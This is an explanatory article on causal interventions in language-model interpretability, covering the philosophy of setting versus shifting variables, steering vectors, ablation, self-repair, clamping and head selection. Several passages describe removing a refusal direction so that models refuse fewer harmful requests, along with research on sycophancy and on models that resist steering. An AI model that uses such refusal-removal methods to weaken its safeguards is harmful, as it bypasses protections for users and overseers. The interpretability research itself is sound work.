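- No unmeasured variable is a common cause of two measured ones. This is called causal sufficiency.
- Causal effects do not cancel out exactly, so every independence in the data comes from the shape of the graph. This is called faithfulness.
- Each intervention acts directly on one variable and is independent of the others.
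- Each experiment reveals the true dependencies, without sampling error.

The single parametric experiment also requires more tests of conditional independence, and each test holds more variables constant, so the scientist needs more data to reach the same statistical power. Hidden common causes are another difficulty, because they still influence a variable after a shift. Eberhardt and Scheines give two graphs over three variables, each with a hidden common cause for every pair. The graphs differ by one arrow, but no parametric intervention on the three variables can tell them apart.

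But shifting can still reveal the direction of causation when a common cause is hidden. In the linear example, if U were hidden, random additions to H would still correlate with Y, while random additions to Y would not correlate with H. That is enough to establish the arrow from H to Y. Eberhardt and Scheines conclude that neither kind of intervention is stronger in general.

### When the wiring is known

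These counts matter less for a network's activations, because the researcher already knows the possible directions of causation. Layer 10 can affect layer 20, but not the reverse in the same forward pass. The software can record every activation, so there are no hidden common causes at that level. The researcher still has to find out how large the effects are and what the quantities stand for.

Exact repetition also removes the main weakness of shifting. Hidden common causes mislead a scientist who compares different cases, such as people with different incomes, but these causes are the same in two runs on the same prompt. A researcher can therefore measure a shift's effect on that prompt with two runs and no independence tests. The researcher still needs statistics to generalize from the tested prompts to others.

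The faithfulness assumption fails in a network. Eberhardt notes in *Direct Cause* that deterministic causal relations trivially violate it, and a forward pass is deterministic. In the linear example, U determines both H and Y, so H and Y show no dependence among prompts with the same U. A discovery algorithm that uses only recorded activations could therefore miss the arrow from H to Y, whereas a single edit to H reveals it.

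"One experiment" can take many runs. Suppose each of 1,000 components has its own linear effect on a logit. A researcher could add random amounts to all of them in the same run, but each run gives only one equation in the 1,000 unknown effects. Finding them all takes at least 1,000 edited runs, as many as shifting the components one at a time, unless the researcher knows something more, such as that most of the effects are zero.

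Researchers can also set several places at once to find the route an effect takes. For example, they can change a component at layer 10 while holding an attention head at layer 15 to its values from the unedited run. Any change that remains in the output must have reached it by a route that bypasses that head.

### A direct cause that setting cannot detect

Philosophers have also defined a direct cause by holding everything else fixed. James Woodward's 2003 book is the standard statement of the interventionist account of causation. He counts X as a direct cause of Z, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some possible intervention on X changes Z while other interventions hold the remaining variables in the set fixed. All of Woodward's interventions set variables rather than shift them.

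Eberhardt constructed a case in which this definition misses a direct cause that a soft intervention can detect. The case has two models, each with three observed variables, x, y and z, that are either 0 or 1. In the first model, x affects y, and y affects z. A hidden variable u affects both x and z, and a hidden variable v affects both y and z. The second model is the same except that x also affects z directly.

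The two models give different probabilities for z only when u, x and y are all 1. In the first model, z is then 1 with probability 0.8, whatever v is. In the second, the probability is 0.65 if v is 1 and 0.9 if v is 0. Since v is 1 in 40% of cases, the average is

0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.8

so the models look identical to anyone who cannot observe v. Setting x, y or z, alone or in any combination, leaves the averages equal. Observing the system without interfering doesn't help either, because when x is 1, y is equally likely to be 1 for both values of v.

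When v and x are both 1, the soft intervention raises the probability that y = 1 from 0.8 to 0.85. This increases the share of cases with v = 1 among those with x = y = 1 from 40% to about 41.5%. When u is also 1, the average of z falls to about 0.796 in the second model and stays at 0.8 in the first. A scientist with enough data could detect this small difference.

Extending Woodward's definition to include soft interventions would create new problems. A scientist can randomize y without knowing its causes, but changing the probability of y only in cases where v is 1 requires some access to the hidden v. A slightly different soft intervention, on cases where v is 1 and x is 0, would reveal nothing. It can also be unclear what it means to perform the same soft intervention on two different models. Eberhardt accepts that additions to a variable, such as extra income, are easy to understand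 even without knowing all its causes.

No such case can arise when the researcher observes every causal influence, including the noise. This rules it out for raw activations, but not for averages over prompts. In a simpler example of Eberhardt's, s raises the probability of r from 0.2 to 0.8 when a hidden variable w is 0 and lowers it from 0.8 to 0.2 when w is 1. If both values of w are equally common, the average effect is zero. Similarly, an edit could raise a logit by 3 on half the prompts and lower it by 3 on the other half. The mean effect would be zero, as if the edit did nothing, but the researcher can look at each prompt separately, unlike a scientist who cannot observe w.

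When researchers compare two networks, such as a model before and after further training, they need to decide what counts as the same intervention. Adding the same vector to both shifts the component by the same amount, but if training has changed the component's usual value, its final value will differ between them. Setting the component gives it the same value in both.

### Can anyone set a mental state?

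In psychology, the dispute is over whether setting is possible at all. Campbell's *An interventionist approach to causation in psychology* extends the interventionist account to mental causes and asks how reasons can be causes. As Eberhardt and Scheines summarize the argument, nobody can make a mental state independent of its other causes. An experimenter can get a person to believe something, but the belief will still depend on that person's earlier beliefs and experiences. If it did not, one could doubt whether this was still the same person. According to Kaiserman's *Interventionism and mental surgery* (2018), Campbell concluded that the interventionist account must be amended before it can apply to psychology, because it requires interventions to be surgical.

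Software can overwrite a network's activations, so the claim that setting is impossible does not apply to networks. There is still some doubt about whether a state remains the same one after being set, and how much this matters depends on the research question.

Suppose a chat model has a component that represents whether the user is a child, and a researcher sets it to "child" while the prompt comes from a retired surgeon. If the researcher wants to know what later layers do with the value, it does not matter that the prompt gives no reason for it, because the experiment is meant to separate the value from its reasons. But if the researcher wants to know how the model weighs evidence about a user's age, setting the component removes the process under study, and changing the prompt would be better. Shifting the component at least leaves it responsive to the prompt, although nothing in the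 prompt corresponds to the added amount.

The edit may also fail to cut every link, because the surgeon's words still affect the activations at other token positions. Later layers can then receive both the imposed value and evidence against it.

Campbell's worry also depends on how one defines a state. If a belief is partly defined by the reasons that produce it, a value without those reasons is not that belief. A causal variable in a network is defined here by how later computation uses it, so it is still the same variable after its upstream causes are cut. But researchers need those causes to learn what the variable stands for. The evidence that a component stands for "child", for example, is that it varies with the user's age in unedited runs. Researchers should collect that evidence before they cut the connection.

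### Fat-handed interventions

*Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions* (Eronen, 2018) argues that interventions in psychology are likely to be soft and also "fat-handed", meaning that they change several variables at once. Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether negative thoughts cause anxiety. Therapy may reduce patients' negative thoughts, but it may also improve their sleep and give them someone to talk to. If their anxiety falls, the reduction in negative thoughts may have contributed little. The placebo effect creates the same difficulty in drug trials, because taking a pill can help patients recover even if the drug in it does nothing.

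The 2018 version says that we don't yet have the conceptual tools to draw causal conclusions from such interventions. The published version, *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions* (2020), is a little milder and says that nobody knows how far these interventions can support causal conclusions. Eronen adds that psychologists struggle to measure what else an intervention changed, and that they can realistically hold other causes fixed only for groups, which does not show what causes what in an individual.

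Much of this is easier in a neural network. Researchers can avoid a soft intervention by setting a component instead of shifting it, and they can measure the effect on each prompt separately. But even setting a component can be fat-handed, meaning that the intervention directly affects things other than its target.

As an example, suppose an output score depends on how angry and how informal the model's internal state is:

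Y = anger + 3 × informality

A researcher builds a steering vector from angry and calm texts. The angry texts are also less formal, so the vector adds 2 to anger and 1 to informality. The score rises by 5, of which only 2 comes from anger. If the researcher attributes the whole rise to anger, they will estimate an effect of 2.5 per unit of anger, when the true effect is 1. Patching in the activation from an angry text would set both quantities, so it would not separate their effects either.

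A researcher who records every activation after the edit will still miss the change in informality unless they suspect it and have a way to measure it.

Eberhardt and Scheines acknowledge that the theorems on the number of experiments do not hold in general for fat-handed interventions. Philosophers disagree about whether a good test has to avoid such interventions. In *Soft control*, Friend (2024) argues that some interventions scientists need for testing affect variables off the path from cause to effect, and that this is a problem for Woodward's theory. In a steering experiment, these side effects matter most when they influence the measured output, as informality does in the example. If the vector also changed a quantity with no influence on Y, the estimate for anger would not change.

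The more basic difficulty is that a named concept may not be a single variable. Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel, in *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, start by recognizing that no ideal intervention is possible on a higher-level phenomenon that depends on an underlying mechanism without being reducible to it. Any change to the phenomenon also changes something in the mechanism. Sentiment in a network is similar. It exists only as a pattern in the activations, so editing it means editing them.

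Describing an edit as "setting the sentiment" does little harm if each degree of sentiment corresponds to one value of one component. But if many different activations count as "positive", setting the sentiment to positive doesn't specify which one to use, and they may affect the output differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly describes a causal claim as ambiguous when its supposed cause could be manipulated in several ways with different results. A researcher can remove the ambiguity by naming the edit, for example "fixing the component along r at 2". The result is then a finding about r, and the researcher needs separate evidence to connect r to sentiment.

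## Comparing the effects of adding, removing and fixing a direction

Researchers often add a direction to see whether a behaviour starts, and ablate the same direction to see whether the behaviour stops. They usually treat addition as a test of whether the direction is sufficient for the behaviour, and ablation as a test of whether it is necessary. In the best-known example, a direction for refusal in chat models passed both tests (Arditi et al., 2024). Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and ablating it made them refuse fewer harmful ones.

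The two tests can also disagree. Suppose a behaviour depends on two components, A and B, each of which is either on or off.

| What the behaviour requires | Turning A on when both are off | Turning A off when both are on |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | Behaviour starts | Behaviour stops |
| Either A or B | Behaviour starts | Behaviour continues |
| Both A and B | Nothing happens | Behaviour stops |

A researcher who only ablates A in the second row, or only adds A in the third, will conclude that A does nothing. Both conclusions also depend on the prompts. For example, turning A on in the third row does start the behaviour if B is already on. Adding a vector leaves the rest of the prompt's influence in place, so a successful addition shows that the direction is sufficient together with whatever the tested prompts already supply.

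If removing a component stops refusals, that also doesn't show the component is specific to refusal, because ablating one that the model needs to write sentences at all would stop them too.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Adding a vector can produce a behaviour even if other edits would also produce it. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, point out that an effective edit at one place in a network does not show that the behaviour is located there, because edits elsewhere may work equally well. They trained two kinds of edit at the same places in GPT-2 models, one that added a learned vector and one that only multiplied the existing activation by a learned number. Both were trained to switch the model between two answers, such as the right and wrong capital of a country, while disturbing other tokens as little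 as possible.

The vectors and the multipliers did about equally well, although for one 19-token prompt in GPT-2-XL the vectors had 1,459,200 adjustable numbers and the multipliers had 912. Each time Stoehr and colleagues retrained the vectors, they got different directions, but the places with the largest changes varied less. Similarly, Shih and colleagues tested other meaningful directions of the same length in a Qwen model and found effects of 0.61 to 0.67, compared with 0.54 for the intended steering vector and 0.18 for a random one.

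Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, investigated how different vectors can produce the same behaviour. They studied refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. Activation patching usually compares two prompts and looks at a single next token, but steering changes a whole reply and leaves the prompt the same. They therefore patched between a steered and an unsteered run on the same text:

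1. The model writes a reply with the steering vector added.
2. The researchers feed the prompt and this reply back to the model, with and without the vector, so that both runs process identical tokens.
3. At each position in the reply, they take the logit of the steered model's preferred next token minus the logit of the unsteered model's. They skip positions where both models prefer the same token.
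4. For every connection between two components, they estimate how much this difference would change if the connection carried its steered value in an otherwise unsteered run. They average the estimates over positions and replies.

Cheng and colleagues also ran the procedure in reverse, using replies from the unsteered model. They estimated the effects from gradients at ten steering strengths instead of patching each connection, because Gemma has 8,790 connections from the steered layer onwards and Qwen has 195,865.

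They then assembled the highest-scoring connections into a circuit, a part of the network meant to account for the behaviour. To test it, they steered the model but held every connection outside the circuit at its unsteered value. Between 8% and 11% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect on the logits. The remaining connections recovered almost none of it on their own.

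For Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues compared vectors obtained from a difference in means, from training on texts that show the behaviour, and from training on pairs of replies that differ in it. The vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). But their circuits shared about 90% or more of their connections, and a circuit found with one vector also recovered most of the effect of the others. Random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10% of the effect.

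All three vectors were added at the same layer of each model, so the result only compares different sources of a shift. It doesn't show whether ablating a direction, or adding vectors at other layers, works through the same circuit.

Cheng and colleagues also asked which components carry the effect. An attention head computes scores that determine which tokens it reads from, and values that determine what it copies from them. The researchers blocked the vector's influence on the scores and then on the values, and measured how far the refusal rate moved back towards the unsteered rate each time.

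| Influence of the vector that they blocked | Average loss of effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| On attention scores | 8.8 |
| On attention values, including influence through earlier layers | 64.0 |
| On attention values, direct only | 47.0 |
| On MLP layers, direct only | 45.2 |

The experiment blocked the vector's influence on the attention scores by copying all scores from an unsteered run on the same tokens, so it set the scores while shifting the residual stream. The small loss suggests that the vector mostly changes what the heads copy, with little effect on where they read. The vector's direct contribution to a head's output points in the same direction for every prompt and varies only in size. Shifting the residual stream therefore comes close to shifting the outputs of these heads.

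Much of each vector was redundant. Cheng and colleagues could set 85% to 96% of a vector's entries to zero and keep most of its effect if they chose the entries by estimated importance. Setting about 40% to zero at random also weakened the effect only slightly. They tested only refusal, which is unusually easy to steer, so other behaviours may depend on more of the vector or more of the network.

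### Removing a concept

Removal became popular as an answer to a weakness of probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property from activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that probing studies between 2016 and 2019 catalogued a wide range of information present in networks. But a probe can find information that the network never uses.

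Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues published in 2021, tests whether a model uses a property by erasing that property. They used repeated linear projections to remove properties such as part of speech from BERT's activations, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. How well a probe could read a property was a poor predictor of how much removing it worsened the model's predictions.

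They also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. This control is important because erasing a label can also remove a lot of other information. A drop in performance is better evidence about parts of speech when the label is erased with a precise method such as LEACE than with an iterative method that removes many more dimensions.

More precise erasure doesn't necessarily give better control. When Marshall and colleagues tried LEACE on refusal in preliminary experiments, it did not make refusal less dependent on the prompt, and in many cases it made their results worse. Linear erasure can also leave information that a nonlinear layer could recover, so a behaviour that survives it may still depend on the concept.

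### Self-repair

A behaviour can also survive because other parts of the network make up for what was removed. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 prompts about facts. It compared two measures of each layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token, with everything else unchanged. The total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers ablate the layer and let later layers respond.

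For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation can also disrupt the layers that follow. After one attention layer was ablated, a later one often contributed more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred token, lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that regrew its heads, and warned against treating a component as unimportant just because ablating it has little effect.

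The more general name is self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single attention heads on ordinary text:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in many later layers across several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. The logit sometimes rose after the ablation.

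Part of the repair, possibly 30%, came from the rescaling of the residual stream before the final logits. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. The size of this effect depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, resample ablation shortened the stream on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most, mean ablation on 99% and zero ablation on 100%.

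Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does. In their account, some later components always counteract the earlier component, and ablating it ends that counteraction rather than causing them to start compensating.

They tested this on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models that had to judge statements as true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the asserted fact. In every model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of only deleting these core neurons, the researchers set them to a series of values, which they call doses:

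λ = (v − m) ÷ (a − m)

Here a is the neuron's normal value on the prompt, m is the midpoint between a and the neuron's value on the partner prompt, and v is the value the researcher imposes. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value on the partner prompt.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component contributed to the correct verdict. Between −1 and 1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

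contribution = own + γλ

A component with a negative γ is a counterweight. Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −1. In the unedited model, the component contributes −0.5, which works against the correct verdict. When the core's signal is removed, it contributes 0.5. A researcher who ran only the ablation could conclude that a backup had switched on, although the same rule determines the component's contribution in both cases.

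Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at ½ and −½ fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model (1 would be perfect). These results are good evidence against a sudden switch, at least on this task, but not enough to explain self-repair in general. That is because, apart from one known circuit in GPT-2 Small, the experiments covered a single kind of question with a one-word answer, whereas Rushing and Nanda used ordinary text.

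On either account, a component may contribute to the output even if ablating it has little effect. To find out what it contributes, researchers can measure its direct effect, or ablate it while holding later components at their values from the unedited run.

### Fixing a component at a chosen value

The dose formula also shows that ablation may not remove a signal at all. Suppose a neuron's value is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 2. Setting the neuron to zero gives these doses:

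- True statement: (0 − 2) ÷ (3 − 2) = −2
- False statement: (0 − 2) ÷ (1 − 2) = 2

On the true statement, the edit pushes the neuron past its value for a false one. On the false statement, it doubles the signal for "false". Only setting the neuron to 2 removes the difference between the two statements. If the two values were 2.2 and 1.8, zero ablation would give doses of −10 and 10. Mean ablation is closer to neutral on average, but Ahmad and colleagues point out that it can still be a large dose for a pair whose values are close together.

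Affine concept editing fixes the component relative to its averages on texts with and without the behaviour, rather than relative to zero. Marshall and colleagues compared it with plain addition and ablation on ten models, using another language model to judge whether each reply was a refusal. Adding the direction at strength 0 changes nothing, so Llama 3 8B answered harmless requests and refused harmful ones. At strength 1, it refused both. When the component was fixed instead, whether the model refused depended mostly on the setting. It answered both kinds of request at 0 and refused both at 1. Its responses to the two kinds were most alike at −0.5 and 1.5.

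Fixing a direction differed most clearly from ablating it in a recurrent network, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5. Ablating the direction made the model produce nonsense, while fixing the same component at its average on texts without refusal left the output coherent. If a component is usually around 40, for example, setting it to zero is a large change even when the behaviour only moves it between 38 and 42. Ablation alone could not have shown whether the model needed the direction or just needed the component to stay near its usual value.

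The same reasoning applies to a sparse-autoencoder feature. The table compares clamping a feature's strength at 8 with adding 8 to it.

| Strength before the edit | After clamping at 8 | After adding 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | 13 |
| 12 | 8 | 20 |

Clamping and adding are the same edit when the feature is inactive. Only a few features are active on any input, so this will often be the case on most tokens, and comparing the two edits is informative only where the feature was already active. On those tokens, clamping can weaken the feature, as in the last row. Clamping at zero changes nothing where the feature was inactive, so a null result on such prompts is not evidence about whether the model uses the feature.

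The choice of output measure can also hide differences between edits. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) compares steering along directions derived from answer tokens with patching in the activations for another answer. Steering reduced the probability of the correct answer to 0.014 and patching reduced it to 0, so the two look almost equivalent. But the logit difference between the answers was −4.07 with steering and −7.34 with patching. When a probability is already close to zero, a further drop in the logit difference barely changes it.

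### Choosing attention heads by their causal effect

To decide where to make an edit, researchers often train a probe on every attention head and steer the heads whose probes are most accurate. But probe accuracy is not always a good guide to where steering will work. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), steering with vectors derived from probes reduced how often a model abandoned a correct answer when challenged. Steering worked best in the attention heads, while steering the MLP layers was sometimes worse than the baseline.

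Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, choose heads by intervening on them. They take two prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether the answer should be in prose or verse, and record the model's reply to each. They then run the prose prompt with one head's output patched in from the verse prompt, and calculate

score = log P(verse reply) − log P(prose reply)

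The score covers the entire reply, so it can detect a style that isn't apparent from any single word. A head with a high score is a mediator, meaning that part of the prompt's effect on the reply passes through it. The researchers steer the heads with the highest scores.

They compared this with choosing heads by probe accuracy, at random, or by a knockout score computed by setting the head's output to zero. They tested three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters on three tasks: inducing refusal, reducing sycophancy and switching to verse. A reply counted as a success only if judge models gave it full marks for the intended behaviour, fluency and relevance. One steering method added a difference-in-means vector to the chosen heads, and another overwrote their outputs with the mean from the contrasting prompts. The table gives average success rates over the nine combinations of model and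 task.

| How the researchers chose the heads | Adding | Overwriting |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Probe accuracy | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Knockout | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| At random | 0.32 | 0.27 |

With a third method, which trains the edit, the overall averages were 0.40 for patching, 0.34 for probes, 0.27 for random heads and 0.26 for knockouts. A gradient approximation of patching took little compute and did as well as patching itself.

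Knocking out heads identifies those whose absence changes how the model compares the two replies, but some of these heads may have little to do with the difference between the prompts. Patching a head tests whether it transmits that difference, which is closer to what we need to know to build a steering vector.

The advantage of addition over overwriting is harder to interpret. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues multiplied both the added vector and the overwriting mean by factors from 1 to 10 and averaged the results across all factors. Many overwritten heads therefore received several times their normal output, which is a severe test of overwriting. The gap might be smaller if the heads were set to values they normally produce.

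Patching did not win every comparison. For verse in Qwen, overwriting succeeded 45% of the time with heads chosen by probes and 20% with heads chosen by patching. Patching or one of its variants beat the baselines in 94% of comparisons with addition, but in only 44% with the trained edit. On new data sets, the best combinations succeeded in 40% to 80% of cases for refusal but only 10% to 30% for sycophancy.

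In some models and tasks, steering all the heads worked as well as steering the selected ones. For sycophancy on the original prompts, even steering a random 3% of the heads could be enough to succeed 100% of the time. Successful steering at a small set of heads is therefore weak evidence that the model normally relies on those heads. The patching scores are better evidence, because they come from differences that the model's own prompts produce.

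## Allowing for the prompt that a shift leaves in place

A steering vector leaves the prompt's influence in place, so its effect varies from prompt to prompt. In a long answer, the words the model has already written also have an influence.

### An additive model in log-odds

Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives the first with probability p. The log-odds of the first answer are log(p ÷ (1 − p)), which is 0 when the two answers are equally likely. The log-odds also equal the logit of the first answer minus the logit of the second.

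The table compares a vector that adds 2 to the log-odds on every prompt with an edit that fixes them at 1.

| Log-odds before the edit | Probability before the edit | After adding 2 | After fixing at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.73 |

Adding 2 raises the probability by 22 percentage points on the first prompt, 46 on the second and 4 on the third, although it shifts the log-odds by the same amount on all three. Fixing the value instead removes every difference between the prompts, and makes the answer less likely on the third. The average rise therefore depends on which prompts are tested, as in the earlier threshold example.

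Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether real models behave like this. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements, and measured the probability of the answer that matched a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. Before each question they placed up to 128 examples of answers in that persona, and they added a difference-in-means vector for the persona at one layer. With α as the steering strength and N as the number of examples, their model is

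log-odds = b + aα + cNᵏ

Here b is the model's initial tendency to answer in the persona, a is the effect of the vector per unit of strength, and c and k describe how the combined effect of the examples grows with their number. Since k is below 1, each further example adds less than the one before.

The formula comes from Bayes' theorem, in which the log-odds of a hypothesis after seeing evidence are its prior log-odds plus a term for the evidence, which here is the examples. For steering, Bigelow and colleagues assume that the log-odds depend linearly on the activation's component along the persona's direction. Adding the vector then raises the log-odds by the same amount for every prompt, and they interpret this increase as a change in the prior.

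Steering therefore changes how many examples it takes to bring the log-odds to 0. Suppose b is −6, c is 1 and k is 0.5. Without steering, the log-odds reach 0 after 36 examples, because the square root of 36 is 6. A vector that adds 2 to the log-odds reduces this to 16 examples, and one that adds 4 reduces it to 4.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four numbers to average probabilities and then predicted the averages at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.98 across five personas. It was about as high in Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B, but lower, at 0.87, for personas that the model already tended to adopt. Any formula with roughly the right shape would correlate well here, because the probabilities run from near 0 to near 1. Predicting the number of examples at which the persona takes over is a harder test, and the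 correlation there was 0.97.

The fit supports the claim that the effects of the vector and the prompt add in log-odds. It is weaker evidence that the model holds beliefs and updates them, since any component that feeds into the logits linearly would produce the same formula. The formula also fails at high strengths. Beyond a strength of about 3 in either direction for some personas and 1.5 for others, the probability drifted back towards 0.5, even after many examples.

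### How much the effect varies between inputs

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, had already found that a vector shifts the log-odds by different amounts on different inputs, so the additive model does not hold for every input. They steered Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each set covering one behaviour. For each question, they measured, at seven steering strengths, the logit of the answer that showed the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer, and fitted a line to this difference as a function of strength. The slope of the line is the question's steerability.

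Slopes varied widely within every data set. Some were negative, meaning that the vector pushed the model away from the intended answer, and in several data sets this happened on almost half of the questions. Part of the variation was unrelated to the behaviour. For some behaviours the model was easier to steer when the intended answer was labelled B, and for others when it was labelled A, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the examples that produced the vector.

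These results are compatible with a good fit to averages, because averaging partly cancels opposite effects. Bigelow and colleagues report that their model fits averages better than raw data.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) identifies two properties of the activations used to compute a steering vector that predict how reliably it steers. One is whether the differences between individual positive and negative examples point in the same direction as their average, which is the steering vector. The other is how clearly the positive activations separate from the negative ones. Researchers can calculate both before steering.

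How well a vector steers also depends on where in the text its activations come from. *Where Steering Signals Come From* compares vectors that differ only in this respect, on tasks such as mentioning a dog or writing with many emojis. Vectors taken from the last token of an instruction, just before the model starts to answer, succeeded 48% of the time on average, compared with 20% for vectors averaged over finished answers that displayed the behaviour. A failure to steer is therefore weak evidence that the model has no usable direction for the concept, because the vector may be at fault.

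An edit can also cause mistakes on inputs the model was already handling well. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, steered models that had to choose between answering directly, calling a tool, asking for clarification and declining. Their software added a vector only when a classifier recognised a typical mistake from the activations. In Phi-3.5-mini, the net gain was 55 correct decisions, but the classifier also flagged 93 decisions that were already correct, and the vector spoiled 52 of them. Steering did much less harm in Qwen2.5-7B, where it corrected 92 decisions and spoiled 13, for a net gain of 79.

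With four options, steering a model away from one wrong answer can move it to another. In Qwen3-8B, steering changed the decision in about 60% of the mistakes that Li and Li targeted, but only 44% ended at the correct action. The other changed decisions moved to a different mistake. A measure that compares only two answers, such as the logit difference, would not show this.

Researchers who report the average effect of a shift should also report how much the effect varies across inputs, the share of inputs where it went in the wrong direction, and how often the edit broke something that had worked.

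### Generated text as a new upstream cause

So far the model has given one short answer. When it writes several paragraphs, researchers usually add the vector at every generated token, and each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. At each step the edited activation is

h′ = F(prompt, text so far) + αv

After the first token, the vector affects h′ both directly, through αv, and indirectly, through the text the model has already written with the vector added.

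Earlier text can amplify a vector's effect. Suppose the log-odds that a sentence mentions weddings start at −3, a vector adds 2, and each earlier sentence about weddings adds 1, much like the examples in Bigelow and colleagues' prompts. The first sentence mentions weddings with probability 0.27. If it does, the probability rises to 0.50 for the second sentence, and if that one does too, to 0.73 for the third. The vector directly adds 2 each time, so the increase comes from the earlier sentences.

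A researcher can separate the two influences by holding the text constant and varying the vector, as Cheng and colleagues did when they fed identical replies to a steered and an unsteered run. For the reverse comparison, the researcher gives an unsteered model the text that a steered model wrote. This requires a fresh run, because if the researcher only stops adding the vector halfway through an answer, attention heads can still take information from activations at earlier positions, which were computed with the vector in place.

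### Models that correct themselves while steered

Generated text can also counteract the vector. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things like how to calculate a probability, while adding an unrelated sparse-autoencoder direction at every generated token. In one case, the direction represented body positions, and Llama-3.3-70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake, started again and gave a mostly sensible answer, even though the vector was active the whole time. The second attempt still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which is from optics.

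Another language model divided each response into attempts, using only explicit phrases such as "wait, that's not right", and scored every attempt from 0 to 100. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of steered responses and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The other four models, all smaller, improved in fewer than 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart. Vectors made from random Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate of 3.6%, so the effect does not depend on sparse autoencoders. However, the experiment included only one large model, which differs from the others in more than size.

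Restarts were most common at intermediate strengths, because a weak vector left nothing to correct and a strong one made the text too incoherent for the model to correct. Asking the model to get back on track whenever it went off-topic raised the restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%.

McKenzie and colleagues ran a control to test whether this shows a model monitoring its own activations. They took the beginnings of off-topic responses from steered runs and had an unsteered model continue them. The unsteered model corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for a steered model on the same prompts. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering. Reading off-topic text is therefore enough to make a model correct itself, and the active vector seems to hinder correction.

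The improvement after the restart is harder to explain. When the steered model wrote without any earlier text, its continuations scored 8.7 for relevance. They scored 30.4 when they followed an on-topic passage from an unsteered run, and the text that the model wrote after its own corrections scored 54.5. On-topic context accounts for roughly half of the improvement from 8.7 to 54.5. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether the other half comes from the wording of the correction or from some internal mechanism. Selection may also contribute, because they count an episode as resistance only if the later attempt scored higher. The text written after corrections therefore comes only from successful ones, while nobody selected the other continuations for quality.

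They found some evidence of an internal contribution. Setting 26 sparse-autoencoder features to zero reduced the rate of successful self-correction from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing matched random features did not. But the model could equally be using these features to read the text and start over. This recovery takes place over many tokens, unlike self-repair within a single forward pass. Researchers who steer a model for a long answer should therefore check whether the effect lasts to the end.

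### Models that report an injected concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told models in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into them, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. Meanwhile, he added a vector for a word such as "bread" to their activations. He computed the vector by recording the activation on a request to talk about that word and subtracting the average for other words.

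An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the concept, and reported an injection before first mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes cases where the model could have worked out the answer from what it had already written. In one such case, the model denied any injection, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported something odd.

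Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The production models that Lindsey tested gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though their true rate could be as high as about 3%. Base models, which have had no training as assistants, gave many false alarms and did no better than chance overall. So did some variants trained to avoid refusals.

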